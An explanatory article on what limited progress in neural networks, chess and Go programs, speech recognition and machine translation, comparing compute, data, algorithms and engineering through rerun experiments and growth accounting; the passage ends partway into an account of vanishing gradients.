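# Compute, ideas or data: what held back neural networks, computer Go, speech recognition and machine translation

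## What does it mean for compute, ideas or data to hold a field back?

Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have more than once abandoned a method as a failure, only for it to succeed years later. The best-known case is neural networks, programs that learn from examples. Most of the machine-learning community dropped them in the late 1990s. According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, a Princeton student could still leave an AI lecture in 2008 thinking neural networks were a backwater. Four years later AlexNet, a neural network from the University of Toronto, won an annual contest to recognise objects in photographs. Its five best guesses included the right label 85 percent of the time, ten percentage points better than the previous winner.

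Machine translation has a similar history. In March 1988 an anonymous referee for COLING, a computational linguistics conference, wrote in a review of a paper on statistical translation that the approach had been "universally recognized as mistaken by 1950" and that "The crude force of computers is not science." Frederick Jelinek, who had led IBM's work on statistical speech recognition and translation, made the review public in an award speech, Jelinek (2009), *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*. By then statistical systems dominated machine translation. The blog post *crude force of computers is not science* (2010) reprints the review.

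The reasons people gave for giving up were often wrong too. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) recall in a *Nature* review that in the late 1990s researchers commonly thought training a neural network would get stuck in a poor "local minimum", a setting that no small adjustment improves. This rarely happens with large networks, and training nearly always ends at solutions of similar quality. All three had supported neural networks while they were out of favour, so this is the account of people whose view prevailed. People still disagree about what had been missing. Hinton later blamed several things, including slow computers and badly chosen starting values.

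Neural networks in the 1990s, computer Go, speech recognition and machine translation offer good evidence on the question. Each field stalled for years or decades and then succeeded. Researchers at the time wrote explanations for the lack of progress, which readers can now compare with what ended each stall.

### The four inputs

In most of those explanations, the field was short of one of four inputs. Compute is the amount of calculation available for training or running a system. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication, and measure a machine's speed in FLOP per second. Data means the examples a system learns from, such as labelled photographs, transcribed speech or translated text. Ideas are algorithms, network designs and training methods. Engineering is the software, tuning and skill that make a known idea work in practice.

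Other authors divide the inputs differently. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists data, specialised labour and compute. *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* (Zach Brown and Alex Fogelson, MIT FutureTech, 2026) leaves out engineering and splits compute into hardware efficiency and the money to buy hardware. Money can buy more of any input, so it works better as a shared budget than as a separate input.

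A neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit j multiplies the numbers xᵢ it receives from the layer below by adjustable weights wᵢⱼ and adds up the products to get zⱼ = Σ wᵢⱼxᵢ. It then outputs yⱼ = f(zⱼ), where f is a fixed function. In a network that recognizes handwritten digits, the inputs are the brightness of each pixel, and the last layer gives ten scores, one for each digit from 0 to 9.

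Training sets the weights. A program shows the network an example, compares the network's scores with the right answer, and works out whether a tiny increase in each weight would raise or lower the error. It then changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats this over many examples. Backpropagation, the standard way to do the calculation, starts at the output and works back one layer at a time, so one backward pass covers all the weights.

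In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) trained a network with 12.11 million weights on 60,000 images of digits. Each pass through the images took about 730 billion weight adjustments, and the full training run took more than 10¹⁵ adjustments in total.

A network can do well on its training examples by memorising them, so researchers judge it on examples they have held back. Test error is the share of those that it gets wrong. The textbook chapter *Generalization* explains that this is an estimate, because nobody can calculate the error over every case that might arise. The network built by Cireşan and colleagues missed 35 of 10,000 test digits, a test error of 0.35 percent. Other fields use other measures, such as playing strength in Go or the share of words that a speech recogniser gets wrong.

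### What makes a constraint binding

Performance can be written as P = f(compute, data, ideas, engineering). The formula only helps to state the question clearly, because nobody has measured this function for any of the four fields, and ideas and engineering have no natural unit. The binding constraint, or bottleneck, is the input that would have improved results most at a given time and budget if it had been increased while the others stayed fixed.

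Economists have worked with this idea for longer. In *Growth Diagnostics*, Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005) advised governments of poor countries to look for the obstacle whose removal would bring the largest direct gain, instead of working through long lists of reforms. They measure each obstacle by the benefit of easing it slightly, which falls to zero once the obstacle no longer binds. They also warn that the biggest distortion need not be the one that matters. For example, lifting a heavy tax on foreign borrowing will do little for growth if firms see nothing worth investing in.

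The same warning applies to AI. Neural networks in the 1990s had a tiny fraction of the compute and data that their successors had, but we can't tell from the size of either gap whether compute or data held back results at the time.

### Complements and substitutes

How much a shortage of one input holds a field back depends on whether the other inputs can make up for it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), an economic model of AI research, expresses this as an elasticity, the percentage by which output rises when one input rises by 1 percent and the others stay fixed. An input becomes a bottleneck when the others complement it and cannot replace it.

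Strict complements are the extreme case, where P = min(compute, data, ideas, engineering) and only the scarcest input counts. At the milder end, inputs are partial substitutes. A simple formula for that case is the geometric mean, P = (compute × data × ideas × engineering)^¼. Suppose a field scores 1 on compute and 16 on everything else:

| Compute, data, ideas, engineering | P, strict complements | P, partial substitutes |
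|---|---|---|
| 1, 16, 16, 16 | 1 | 8 |
| 2, 16, 16, 16 | 2 | 9.5 |
| 1, 32, 16, 16 | 1 | 9.5 |
| 16, 16, 16, 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 1, 256, 16, 16 | 1 | 16 |

If compute and data are strict complements, compute is the binding constraint. Doubling it doubles performance, but performance stays at 1 even with 256 units of data.

When inputs are partial substitutes, it is harder to say which one holds a field back. Doubling any of the four raises performance from 8 to about 9.5, and sixteen times the data helps as much as sixteen times the compute. Compute stands out only if we add the same amount of each input. One more unit of compute raises performance to 9.5, while one more unit of data raises it to 8.1. The definition mentions a budget because the fair comparison is between the amounts of each input that the same money or effort would have provided.

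A field can also be short of two inputs at once. If compute and data are strict complements and both equal 1, raising either one alone achieves nothing, so no single input meets the definition of a binding constraint. A researcher who adds only compute and another who adds only data will both see no gain, and both may reasonably conclude that the method is no good.

Something similar happened with ImageNet, a collection of 14 million labelled photographs. The organisers of the ImageNet contest gave contestants 1.4 million of the images, far more than the field was used to. The winners in 2010 and 2011 used support vector machines, then the favoured method, and barely improved on earlier work. Accuracy jumped in 2012, when a Toronto team won with AlexNet, a neural network trained on the same images using fast graphics chips.

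In other cases, one input did replace another. IBM's speech recogniser of the 1980s estimated how likely a word was from the two words before it. A vocabulary of 5,000 words allows 125 billion three-word sequences, most of which never occur in any training text, so the recogniser would have failed whenever a speaker used one it had not seen. Jelinek describes how his group made up for the missing data with an idea called smoothing, a mathematical technique that gives unseen sequences a small probability. The group later found cleverer methods that improved results further, but judged them not worth the complication, particularly once the internet supplied enormous amounts of text to use instead.

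Cireşan and colleagues used compute as a substitute for data. Before each pass through the training digits, they stretched, rotated and distorted them, so the network rarely trained on the same image twice.

It is hard to measure how far one input can replace another, even for today's companies. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated how far research labour can replace compute at leading AI developers. In their baseline model, the two are strong substitutes. When they allowed for the growing size of frontier experiments, they found that the two are strong complements, with almost no scope for replacement. Whether compute appeared to be a bottleneck therefore depended on the choice of model. Their data were limited, and records from the 1990s are even thinner.

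### Three meanings of "not enough"

People who say a field lacked compute may mean that no adequate machine existed, that one existed but cost too much, or that an affordable one was on sale but nobody in the field used it. Each of these problems has a different remedy.

MIT FutureTech uses a thought experiment to show the difference between impossible and unaffordable. Training a current frontier model takes about 10²⁶ FLOP. ENIAC, the American army's computer of 1946, ran at about 500 FLOP per second and would have needed about six million billion years. MIT FutureTech estimates the cost at 70 million times the current output of the world economy. Titan, the largest supercomputer of 2012, would have needed about 470 years at a realistic workload, so a buyer would have wanted dozens of them, costing about $12 billion in total in today's money. A government or a giant company could have paid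 that, but a university group could not. The exercise assumes that the necessary algorithms and data were already available, which they were not in either year.

The remaining possibility, that a suitable machine existed but nobody used it, is the easiest to overlook afterwards. Cireşan and colleagues noted that deep networks seemed to work no better than shallow ones, and asked whether they really failed or just needed longer training. They ran plain backpropagation, which by 2010 was decades old, on a graphics card made for video games. The card ran it 40 times faster than an ordinary processor, so their largest network trained in under five days instead of about six months. The result beat the best published error rates on the digits test, 0.39 and 0.40 percent, which more elaborate methods had set. The margin was only four or five images in 10,000, but it matters more that such an old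 and simple method could compete at all.

Graphics cards had been around since 1999, and by 2005 a few researchers had run small neural networks on them, with modest gains in speed. Few others tried, partly because the cards were hard to program. Until the chipmaker Nvidia released CUDA, its general programming system, in 2006 and 2007, programmers had to write every calculation as if it were a graphics operation. Even then demand was weak, and Understanding AI reports that downloads of CUDA peaked in 2009 and fell for three years. "Hardware overhang" is the usual term for a situation in which existing machines could already do a task and only the right algorithm is missing.

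Data can be missing in the same three ways. Web-scale text did not exist before the web. Other data existed but was too expensive. In the late 1980s Jelinek wanted a large shared collection of American English, but thought IBM was the wrong place for it because owners of texts would charge such a rich company too much. Labelled photographs fell between these two cases. Fei-Fei Li, the computer scientist who created ImageNet, calculated that students would need more than 18 years to label her images. Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, cut that to two years. Once ImageNet was finished, few people used it. In 2009 the main computer vision conference gave it a poster but no talk, and three years passed before a deep neural network entered the ImageNet contest.

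An idea can be unknown, published but ignored, or known but badly implemented. Backpropagation went through all three stages. In the 1960s nobody knew an efficient way to train a network of several layers. Several groups found the method independently during the 1970s and early 1980s, but few people noticed until David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised it in 1986.

After that, researchers knew the method but often got poor results from it. As late as 2013, many considered deep networks almost impossible to train with the small downhill steps of ordinary gradient descent. In *On the importance of initialization and momentum in deep learning* (2013), Ilya Sutskever and colleagues matched the results of a much more elaborate technique by choosing the random starting weights carefully and letting successive steps build up speed on a suitable schedule. Sutskever's doctoral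 thesis, *Training Recurrent Neural Networks*, concludes that earlier failures with recurrent networks, which process sequences such as text, came partly from faulty starting weights. A better way to choose starting weights could count as an idea or as engineering, and some disputes about "algorithms" are really about how to classify it.

### Immediate and underlying constraints

A shortage usually has a cause of its own. Hausmann and colleagues first ask what is holding economic growth down, for example a high cost of finance, and then what causes it, perhaps government deficits or poorly run banks. The immediate constraint is the input that was short at the time, and the underlying constraint is the cause of that shortage.

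A shortage of labelled images is a fair explanation for why computer vision made little progress before 2009. But Li's team built ImageNet by finding photographs through Google's image search and labellers through Amazon's marketplace. Neither service existed in the mid-1990s, and both depended on cheap computers, cheap storage and fast networks. On this view, data was the immediate constraint and hardware the underlying one. MIT FutureTech extend the argument to ideas.

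The chain of causes can also lead away from hardware. Li has said that before ImageNet "people did not believe in data", and a mentor told her in 2007 that she had taken the idea too far. If anyone could have used cheap labelling but only one group thought it worthwhile, the underlying constraint was researchers' opinion of the value of data.

Two historians can therefore agree on every fact and still name different bottlenecks, because one stops at the immediate constraint and the other asks what caused it. Experiments help with only part of this disagreement. Training a 1990s network on many more images can show whether a lack of data held it back, but not why those images weren't available in 1995. That depends on prices, infrastructure and what researchers believed at the time.

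## How can a past bottleneck be tested today?

Researchers can test an old claim about a bottleneck in two main ways. In a rerun experiment, they run an old system with modern resources, or a modern system with old ones, and change one input at a time. They can also take a field's results over many years and work out how much of the improvement came from each input, as economists do for national output in growth accounting.

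### Rebuilding a digit reader from 1989

In 1989 Yann LeCun and his colleagues at AT&T trained a neural network to read handwritten digits from American postal envelopes. It had 9,760 weights and learned from 7,291 images of 16 by 16 pixels. The network that Cireşan's group trained in 2010 had about 1,200 times as many weights. Training the 1989 network took three days on a Sun workstation, and the finished network misread 102 of 2,007 test digits.

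Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, rebuilt this network in 2022. He followed the original paper as closely as he could, and his laptop finished the training in about 90 seconds. His copy misread 82 test digits. He then kept the size of the network and the number of training images fixed and brought in newer methods one after another:

1. He changed the formula that scores the network's mistakes. The network now got every training image right, but test errors rose to 87, a sign that it was memorising.
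2. He switched to AdamW, a newer rule for deciding how far to move each weight. Errors fell to 72.
3. He shifted the training images at random by up to one pixel, so that the network saw more variety, and made 60 passes through them instead of 23. Errors fell to 43.
4. He added dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training so that the network cannot rely on any one of them, and made 80 passes. He also gave the units a simpler output function, which did little by itself. Errors fell to 32.

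Separately, Karpathy tried more data. He raised the number of training images to 50,000, about seven times as many, using MNIST, a larger collection of handwritten digits. The number of misread test digits in the four cases was:

| | 7,291 training images | 50,000 training images |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 methods | 82 | 54 |
| Modern methods | 32 | 24 |

Methods and data together removed 58 errors, but the table does not show how many to credit to each, because the split depends on which we assume came first. If the methods came first, they removed 50 errors and the extra data removed 8. If the data came first, it removed 28 and the methods removed 30. The methods' share of the credit is therefore 86 percent in the first case and 52 percent in the second.

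The usual remedy is to average over the possible orders, which attributes 40 of the 58 errors to methods and 18 to data. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value. It favours neither order, but it doesn't show what was holding the system back in 1989. That requires comparing the first steps, 50 for methods and 28 for data, because they show what each input would have done alone.

The order problem comes partly from counting errors instead of comparing percentages. The modern methods removed 61 percent of errors on the small dataset and 56 percent on the large one, while the extra data removed 34 percent with the old methods and 25 percent with the new ones. These percentages vary much less than the counts. The remaining difference probably reflects a real overlap between the methods and the extra data, because shifting images by a pixel, which accounted for 29 of the 50 errors removed,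 is an easy way to make more data. The last comparison is also uncertain, because the gap between 32 and 24 is eight digits and chance alone can easily move a count of that size by five.

The table also omits the compute used. LeCun's group trained the network with 23 passes over 7,291 images, or 167,693 presentations. Karpathy's run with more data and the old methods made 100 passes over 50,000 images, or 5 million presentations, about 30 times as many. On the 1989 workstation, that run would have taken roughly 90 days, compared with three for the original.

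Karpathy concluded that a larger dataset would have been an effective way to improve the 1989 system without slowing the finished network. But LeCun's group would have had to label some 43,000 more images and then wait three months for a single training run. Fewer passes through the data might have given most of the gain, though Karpathy did not report trying that. The modern methods would have added less training time, lengthening a run from three days to almost 12 by his estimate.

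For a group with one workstation, then, ideas were the main limit on this system. The comparison ignores the decades researchers took to find and test those ideas. It also covers only the first round of improvement. After reaching 32 errors, Karpathy tried several more recent techniques and got little from them. Some of the best-known ones only matter in much larger networks, and a miniature vision transformer, a newer design, did worse than the 1989 design at the same amount of compute. He thought that a time traveller to 1989 would soon have needed a bigger computer to make further progress.

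### Chess in both directions

The best evidence from rerunning old programs comes from chess, though it is not one of the four fields. Old chess programs still work, and all of them can be rated on the Elo scale. As Regan explains in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, the gap between two Elo ratings gives an expected result. A player rated x points above an opponent should score a share of 1/(1 + 10^(−x/400)) of the points, or about 76 percent for a 200-point gap. Garry Kasparov, the world champion who lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, peaked at 2851.

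A chess program looks ahead through possible moves and replies and scores the positions it reaches. Faster hardware lets it examine more positions per move. Better software judges positions more accurately or skips lines of play that cannot affect the choice. A researcher can make a modern computer imitate an old one by limiting how many positions the program examines.

Hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, applied this method to Stockfish 8, one of the strongest conventional engines. He played 10,000 games between Stockfish, slower versions of it and a series of older engines. Stockfish fell to Kasparov's level at about 68 million instructions per second, and a 486 PC from 1994 could run 70 million. On this estimate, the better software would have let a home computer beat Kasparov three years before Deep Blue did with 30 processors and 480 specially built chess chips.

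A year later, Hippke revised the date in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), using measurements of Stockfish's speed on old processors instead of inferring it from their general speed. By this estimate, Stockfish needed a 1997 home computer to reach Kasparov's level. Contemporary PC engines reached it only around 2006, so the hardware overhang was about ten years, down from the 15 implied by his earlier figures. His speed estimates for the oldest machines could be off by a factor of a few. He also kept memory constant, which favours the modern program, but adapting Stockfish to old machines could probably make it run faster.

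The experiments above run new software on old hardware. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano offered up to $10,000 for a clean experiment that also ran old software on new hardware. He suspected that some apparent improvements in software are adaptations to bigger computers. An engine designed to examine millions of positions per move may have little advantage when it can examine only thousands. If so, comparing an old engine with a new one at modern speed will exaggerate how much a 1990s programmer could have gained from modern ideas.

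Hippke ran the reverse test in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021). The old engine, Rebel 6, had a rating of 2415 on a 1994 Pentium PC. Stockfish 13 on a modern PC had a rating of 3630, 1,215 points higher. Hippke gave both engines the same modern hardware and played 1,911 games. Rebel drew 18 and lost the rest, which put it about 941 points behind Stockfish. The new hardware had therefore raised Rebel's rating by 274 points, to 2689. Hippke attributed 23 percent of the 1,215-point gap to compute and 77 percent to algorithms. With his margin of error of 63 points, the compute share is between about 17 and 28 percent.

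These shares also depend on order, because Hippke upgraded Rebel's hardware first and its software second. His other measurements allow a rough estimate for the reverse order. On the Pentium, Rebel examined about 90,000 positions per move. Limited to the same number, Stockfish 8 would have a rating between 2802 and 2977, 390 to 560 points above Rebel. New software would account for a third to a half of the gap, and new hardware for the rest. The estimate is rough because it mixes two versions of Stockfish and because examining a position takes different amounts of work in different programs. But the difference between 77 percent and a third to a half is too large for these problems alone to explain.

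Other tests of chess engines give a similar spread. *Are improvements in computer chess due mostly to hardware or software?* (VandeWettering, 2014) reports an experiment by Robert Hyatt, who wrote the engine Crafty. On the same machine, the 2010 version of Crafty was 360 points stronger than the 1995 version. Hyatt estimated that each doubling of speed added about 80 points, so the thousandfold increase in speed, or ten doublings, would have added about 800. He thought both numbers were too high but trusted the ratio between them.

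Hippke also compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. Processors of similar price became about eight times faster over that period, and eight times the compute raised the old version's rating by 189 points. That is half of the gap between the two versions on an independent rating list, but 30 percent of the gap measured by Stockfish's developers, who play versions of the engine against each other, a method that tends to exaggerate their differences.

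| Comparison | Years covered | Share credited to hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Crafty, old and new versions (Hyatt) | 1995–2010 | about 70% |
| Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13 (Hippke) | 2013–2021 | 30–50% |
| Rebel 6 and Stockfish 13 (Hippke) | 1994–2020 | 23% |

Much of the disagreement comes from diminishing returns. Hippke's measurements of Stockfish 8 start at 17.5 million positions per move. Cutting that by a factor of 16 lowered its rating by 97 Elo points, a second such cut lowered it by another 403, and a third by another 899. The Elo gain from doubling compute therefore depends heavily on the starting point. Hyatt multiplied one typical figure by ten doublings, which overstates hardware's contribution if the later doublings add less. Old engines such as Rebel also gain less and less from extra compute, and the share of progress attributed to software grows with the length of the period.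 Hippke concluded that no fixed percentage is a good answer, and suggested that compute explains about half of the progress over ten years and about 22 percent over 25.

The answer also depends on the level of play chosen as the target. Christiano used Hippke's results to ask what it would have taken to match Fritz, which won the world computer championship in 1995. Modern software could do it with about 50 times less compute, while modern hardware made the same compute more than a thousand times cheaper, so hardware had contributed more. For reaching the 2015 level of play, software looked far more important, because no affordable amount of extra compute would get the old engine there.

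Chess programmers sometimes disagree about where software ends and hardware begins. A participant in *Hardware vs Software*, a thread on the forum TalkChess, recalled Hyatt saying in 2008 that hardware deserved the credit for the rise in ratings. The participant objected that alpha-beta pruning, which skips lines of play that cannot change the result, cuts the number of moves considered at each step from about 40 to about 6. A search six steps ahead then covers fewer than 50,000 positions instead of about four billion.

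In a later thread, *The future of computer chess*, one programmer argued that an algorithm too big for the 64 kilobytes available to a 1980s chess computer might count as hardware progress. Another replied that a recent version of Stockfish, without its neural network, easily beat Fruit, an engine from 2005, on the same hardware even when Stockfish had a thousandth of the thinking time. Both can be right, because Stockfish is much better software and some of its ideas could not have run on 1980s machines.

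Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) ran the same two-way test outside games in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT Solving*, using SAT solvers, which are programs that search for true-or-false values satisfying a logical formula. They ran solvers from 1996 to 2003 on a computer from 2019, and solvers from 2016 to 2019 on a computer from 1999, with 900 seconds for each problem. The newer solvers on the older computer did at least as well. But the researchers had to choose problems that were neither beyond the old solvers nor too easy for the new ones. Harder problems would have made the old solvers look worse, for the same reason that a comparison at the 2015 level favours modern chess software.

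### Dividing up the record of progress

Reruns need a working copy of the old system, which most fields don't have, but growth accounting needs only the results and some idea of the inputs. In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), Katja Grace used the simplest form of growth accounting. She took the overall improvement in a field, estimated how much faster hardware would have contributed by itself, and credited the rest to algorithms. Across her six areas, algorithms contributed roughly 50 to 100 percent as much as hardware, or between a third and a half of the total improvement.

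Chess programs had gained about 50 Elo points a year for four decades, and Go programs about one stone (the unit of Go handicaps) a year for three. Grace judged the data consistent with hardware being responsible for about half the improvement in both games. She called the chess estimates very noisy, and her sources show why. In 2008 the Swedish Chess Computer Association moved its rating list to much faster computers, and the average program gained 120 points. At almost the same time a much stronger engine, Deep Rybka 3, took over the top of the list, so the effects of faster hardware and better software cannot be separated using the list alone.

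An older attempt, by Levy and Newborn, had a different flaw. They estimated that searching one level deeper added 200 points to a chess program's rating, and supported the figure with the historical record from 1978 to 1989. Grace pointed out that their calculation works only if chess software made almost no progress in those 11 years, which is hard to believe.

The choice of fields adds another bias. Grace warned that many of her figures are optimistic because people write about algorithms that have improved quickly. Her data are also old, and AI Impacts, a research group that republished her findings, noted in 2017 that machine learning had since progressed faster.

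Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, used a statistical model instead of subtraction. They took published results on ImageNet since AlexNet in 2012, with the compute and number of training images behind each model, and fitted a formula for the share of images that a model labels correctly:

P ≈ σ(C) × σ(D)

Here σ is a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. C is effective compute, which grows with the logarithm of the compute used in training and with the calendar year. D is the equivalent for data. If a model from 2020 beats one from 2015 that used the same compute and the same images, Erdil and Besiroglu attribute the difference to the year term and count it as algorithmic progress. To divide the gain between any two models among compute, data and the year, they averaged each factor's contribution over all six orders in which the three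 could have changed.

| From | To | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ResNet50 | 65% | 35% | none |
| AlexNet | ViT-e | 42% | 44% | 15% |
| ResNet50 | ViT-e | 34% | 41% | 25% |
| ResNeXt-101 | BiT-L | 25% | 50% | 25% |

Across all the pairs Erdil and Besiroglu tried, algorithms account for 25 to 71 percent of the improvement, with larger shares in the early years. They conclude that algorithms and compute were about equally important. They estimate that new algorithms halved the compute needed for a given result about every nine months, with a 95 percent interval of four to 25 months.

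Their results differ from Karpathy's in that nearly all the algorithmic progress on ImageNet came from using compute more efficiently, and any improvement in the use of data was too small to distinguish from zero. Karpathy's most useful changes, shifted images and dropout, made better use of data by stopping the network from memorising a small dataset. The likely reason for the difference is that he had 7,291 images and the ImageNet researchers had more than a million, so the most useful ideas in each case were the ones that eased the worse shortage.

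The year term is called "algorithms" by convention, but it covers anything other than compute or data that improves with time. Erdil and Besiroglu say that it includes better software libraries for graphics chips, which most people would call engineering. They left out re-implementations of old models because a 2012 network rebuilt with 2020 software may run much more efficiently than the original did. Newer software also affects reruns. Hernandez and Brown rebuilt 15 well-known networks in 2020 and found that the best needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet to match its accuracy. Modern software may have helped all 15, including the oldest, and so hidden some of the progress.

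Hernandez and Brown also had to choose a target accuracy, and they used AlexNet's. Erdil and Besiroglu show that the result depends heavily on this choice. In their model, the compute needed to label 60 percent of images correctly halves every 7.7 months. For 88 percent, it halves about every three weeks, because the early designs would need enormous amounts of compute to reach that accuracy.

### When the inputs are complements

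Growth accounting works perfectly if the inputs multiply, as in the formula for partial substitutes, because each input's proportional effect is then the same regardless of which came first. Karpathy's results come fairly close to this pattern.

In the opposite case, compute and data are strict complements, so progress is limited by whichever is scarcer. If both rise from 1 to 16, the one that rises second appears to bring the whole gain of 15. The Shapley value averages over both orders and gives each 7.5. A reader told that compute was responsible for half of the progress would expect more compute alone to have brought half of the gain, but it would have brought none.

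Erdil and Besiroglu's formula lies between these cases. It multiplies σ(C) and σ(D), which are both below 1, so accuracy cannot exceed either one, and a model short of data gains little from more compute. Their averaging addresses the order problem but cannot remove it, and their shares describe all the changes over several years taken together.

The shares can also mislead because growth accounting divides up only the improvement that happened, so an input that did not change gets no credit, even if it was the bottleneck. Between AlexNet and ResNet50, the data share is zero because both networks trained on the same 1.28 million images. That zero does not show whether more images would have helped in 2012.

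### What knowledge, old data and hindsight do to the results

The most serious weakness of reruns is that they can use knowledge from after the period being tested. Modern chess engines contain results that took large amounts of modern compute to find. Regan notes that programmers now use massive testing to set the weights with which an engine judges positions. Stockfish 13, which beat Rebel, also uses a neural network to judge positions. When such an engine runs on a simulated PC from the 1990s, the test counts the compute used during the game but not the compute used to develop the engine. Christiano wanted to exclude anything that the owners of the old machine could not have worked out themselves with the resources they had, or at least to measure how much it helped. Some of it helps very little. Hippke estimates that the largest endgame tables, which list the best move in every position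 with seven pieces or fewer and take up 140 terabytes, add about 50 Elo points.

Running modern software on old hardware can hide the modern compute used to develop it, and this problem is much larger for neural networks. A commenter on Christiano's post gave the example of KataGo, a Go program that reaches a strong amateur level on one processor core while barely searching at all. Old Go programs could not reach that level even on large clusters. But KataGo's strength comes from training that no 1990s computer could have done, so the comparison doesn't measure software progress alone. Karpathy's rerun has less of this problem because he trained his network from scratch and counted the training passes.

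Old datasets can also be lost. Karpathy believed that the 1989 images were gone, so he shrank MNIST digits to 16 by 16 pixels instead. He may have been wrong, because a collection of American postal digits with exactly the same split, 7,291 for training and 2,007 for testing, is still available. Its users regard an error rate of 2.5 percent as excellent, while Karpathy's modern methods got 1.6 percent on his substitute, which suggests that his digits were easier. His comparison between methods and data may still hold, but his 32 errors don't show how many LeCun's group would have made. MNIST itself lost 50,000 of its original 60,000 test digits, which other researchers later rebuilt by working out how the originals had been processed.

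The original paper was also incomplete. It deliberately left out how two of the layers were connected, so Karpathy had to guess. His copy made 20 fewer errors than the original, and he could not explain why.

The last problem is that a rerun can show that a method would have worked, but not whether anyone would have tried it. Karpathy already knew which changes to make. His five reported runs on the small dataset total 209 passes, which would have taken the 1989 workstation about 27 days, not counting the ideas he tried and dropped. Someone in 1989 who had to find the same recipe among many worse ones might have needed years of machine time. So a faster computer could have helped LeCun's group by letting them test more ideas, even though running their existing method for longer would not have helped much. Someone looking only at the rerun's results would attribute that gain to ideas rather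 than compute.

Researchers also might not have used extra compute if they had been given it. Karpathy recalled that around 2011, progress seemed to depend mainly on better algorithms. If someone had offered him a computer ten times bigger, he said, "I'm not sure what I would have even used it for" (quoted in Willison, 2024).

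## Why did neural networks stall in the 1990s?

The stall in neural networks is well documented because the method's supporters wrote about its problems as the stall began and again after it ended. The stall followed a boom, in which backpropagation spread quickly after 1986. According to a late-1980s article in Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond*, a meeting in San Diego drew 2,000 participants and more than 100 companies were working on neural networks. DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, had published a study that recommended spending $400 million on neural networks over eight years.

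Some of the hoped-for applications succeeded. LeCun's group at Bell Labs, AT&T's research laboratory, developed convolutional networks, in which groups of units share one set of weights to detect the same small pattern at every position in an image. LeCun estimates in *Deep Learning Hardware* (2019) that by the late 1990s his team's system read 10 to 20 percent of all bank cheques in the United States.

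By then most machine-learning researchers had moved to other methods. LeCun dates the loss of interest to the mid-1990s and says it lasted more than a decade. Schmidhuber writes in *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning* (2022) that a history of AI from the early 2000s would have given more space to support vector machines and related kernel methods, which drove many successful applications at the time. A support vector machine separates two classes of examples with the boundary that leaves the widest margin on each side. Its training problem has no poor local minima, so two researchers with the same data and settings get the same answer. A neural network's result depends on its random starting weights and on many choices its builder makes from experience.

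The stall was therefore mainly a collapse of interest, and it happened while one kind of network was profitable. In the lecture slides *Introduction to Deep Learning & Deep Belief Nets*, Hinton gives two reasons why people gave up on backpropagation. It did not seem to make good use of several hidden layers (those between input and output), except in convolutional networks and a related design for speech. It also worked badly in recurrent networks.

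### Local minima and slow learning

The best-known explanation was that training got stuck in poor local minima. Hinton (1989), in *Connectionist Learning Procedures*, illustrated this with a landscape in which each position is one setting of all the weights, the height is the network's error, and training moves downhill. For a simple network without hidden layers, the landscape is a bowl with one lowest point, but hidden layers can create many valleys, and training may stop in one where the error is still high.

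Hinton did not think poor local minima mattered much in practice. Researchers had tried backpropagation on many tasks and had rarely encountered them when the network had a few more units and connections than the task needed. Such a network has many different perfect solutions, so gradient descent is likely to reach one. This view was in print before the stall began, but many researchers went on believing that poor local minima were a serious problem. In 2015, Hinton, LeCun and Bengio gave a similar view as a correction of that belief.

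He considered slow learning a more serious problem. The landscape often contains long ravines with steep sides and an almost flat floor. Suppose a ravine curves 100 times more sharply across its width than along its length. Steps above a certain size overshoot and climb ever higher up the sides. Steps just below that size each cover only about 2 percent of the remaining distance along the floor, so getting 99 percent of the way takes about 230 steps.

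Widrow and Lehr (1990), in *30 Years of Adaptive Neural Networks*, blamed slow computers for keeping neural networks small. Most researchers simulated networks on serial computers, which do one calculation at a time. Networks with fewer than 150 units had still handled simulated vehicle control, speech generation and the detection of undersea mines. Widrow and Lehr hoped that parallel hardware would make harder problems such as speech recognition possible, but warned that even enormous processing power would help little unless people found a way to use it.

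LeCun's figures show how tightly computing power limited research. The Unix workstations on which most machine-learning research ran managed about 10 million FLOP per second, and training a simple convolutional network to read digits could take weeks. ANNA, one of the chips Bell Labs built, ran a network with 130,000 connections in about a thousandth of a second, some 500 times faster than the best workstations, but it sped up only the use of trained networks, not their training. ANNA came close to commercial use before the company chose ordinary programmable processors instead.

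Hinton had reason to doubt that faster hardware would be enough. He cited special circuits that could speed up one learning method about a millionfold. But if learning time grows with the cube of the network's size, a machine a million times faster can train a network only 100 times larger in the same time. So a researcher in 1989 could agree that computers were too slow and still conclude that the field needed better algorithms.

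### Vanishing gradients

Sepp Hochreiter found a more precise explanation in his diploma thesis at the Technical University of Munich in 1991, and set it out again in a later paper, Hochreiter, in *The Vanishing Gradient Problem During Learning Recurrent Neural Nets and Problem Solutions*. Consider a chain with one unit in each layer, along which backpropagation sends an error signal back from the output. When the signal passes back through a unit, the calculation multiplies it by w × f′(z), where w is the weight on the connection and f′(z) is the slope of the unit's output function at its current input z. After q layers the signal has been through q such multiplications:

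signal at the bottom = signal at the top × (w₁f′(z₁)) × (w₂f′(z₂)) × … × (w_q f′(z_q))

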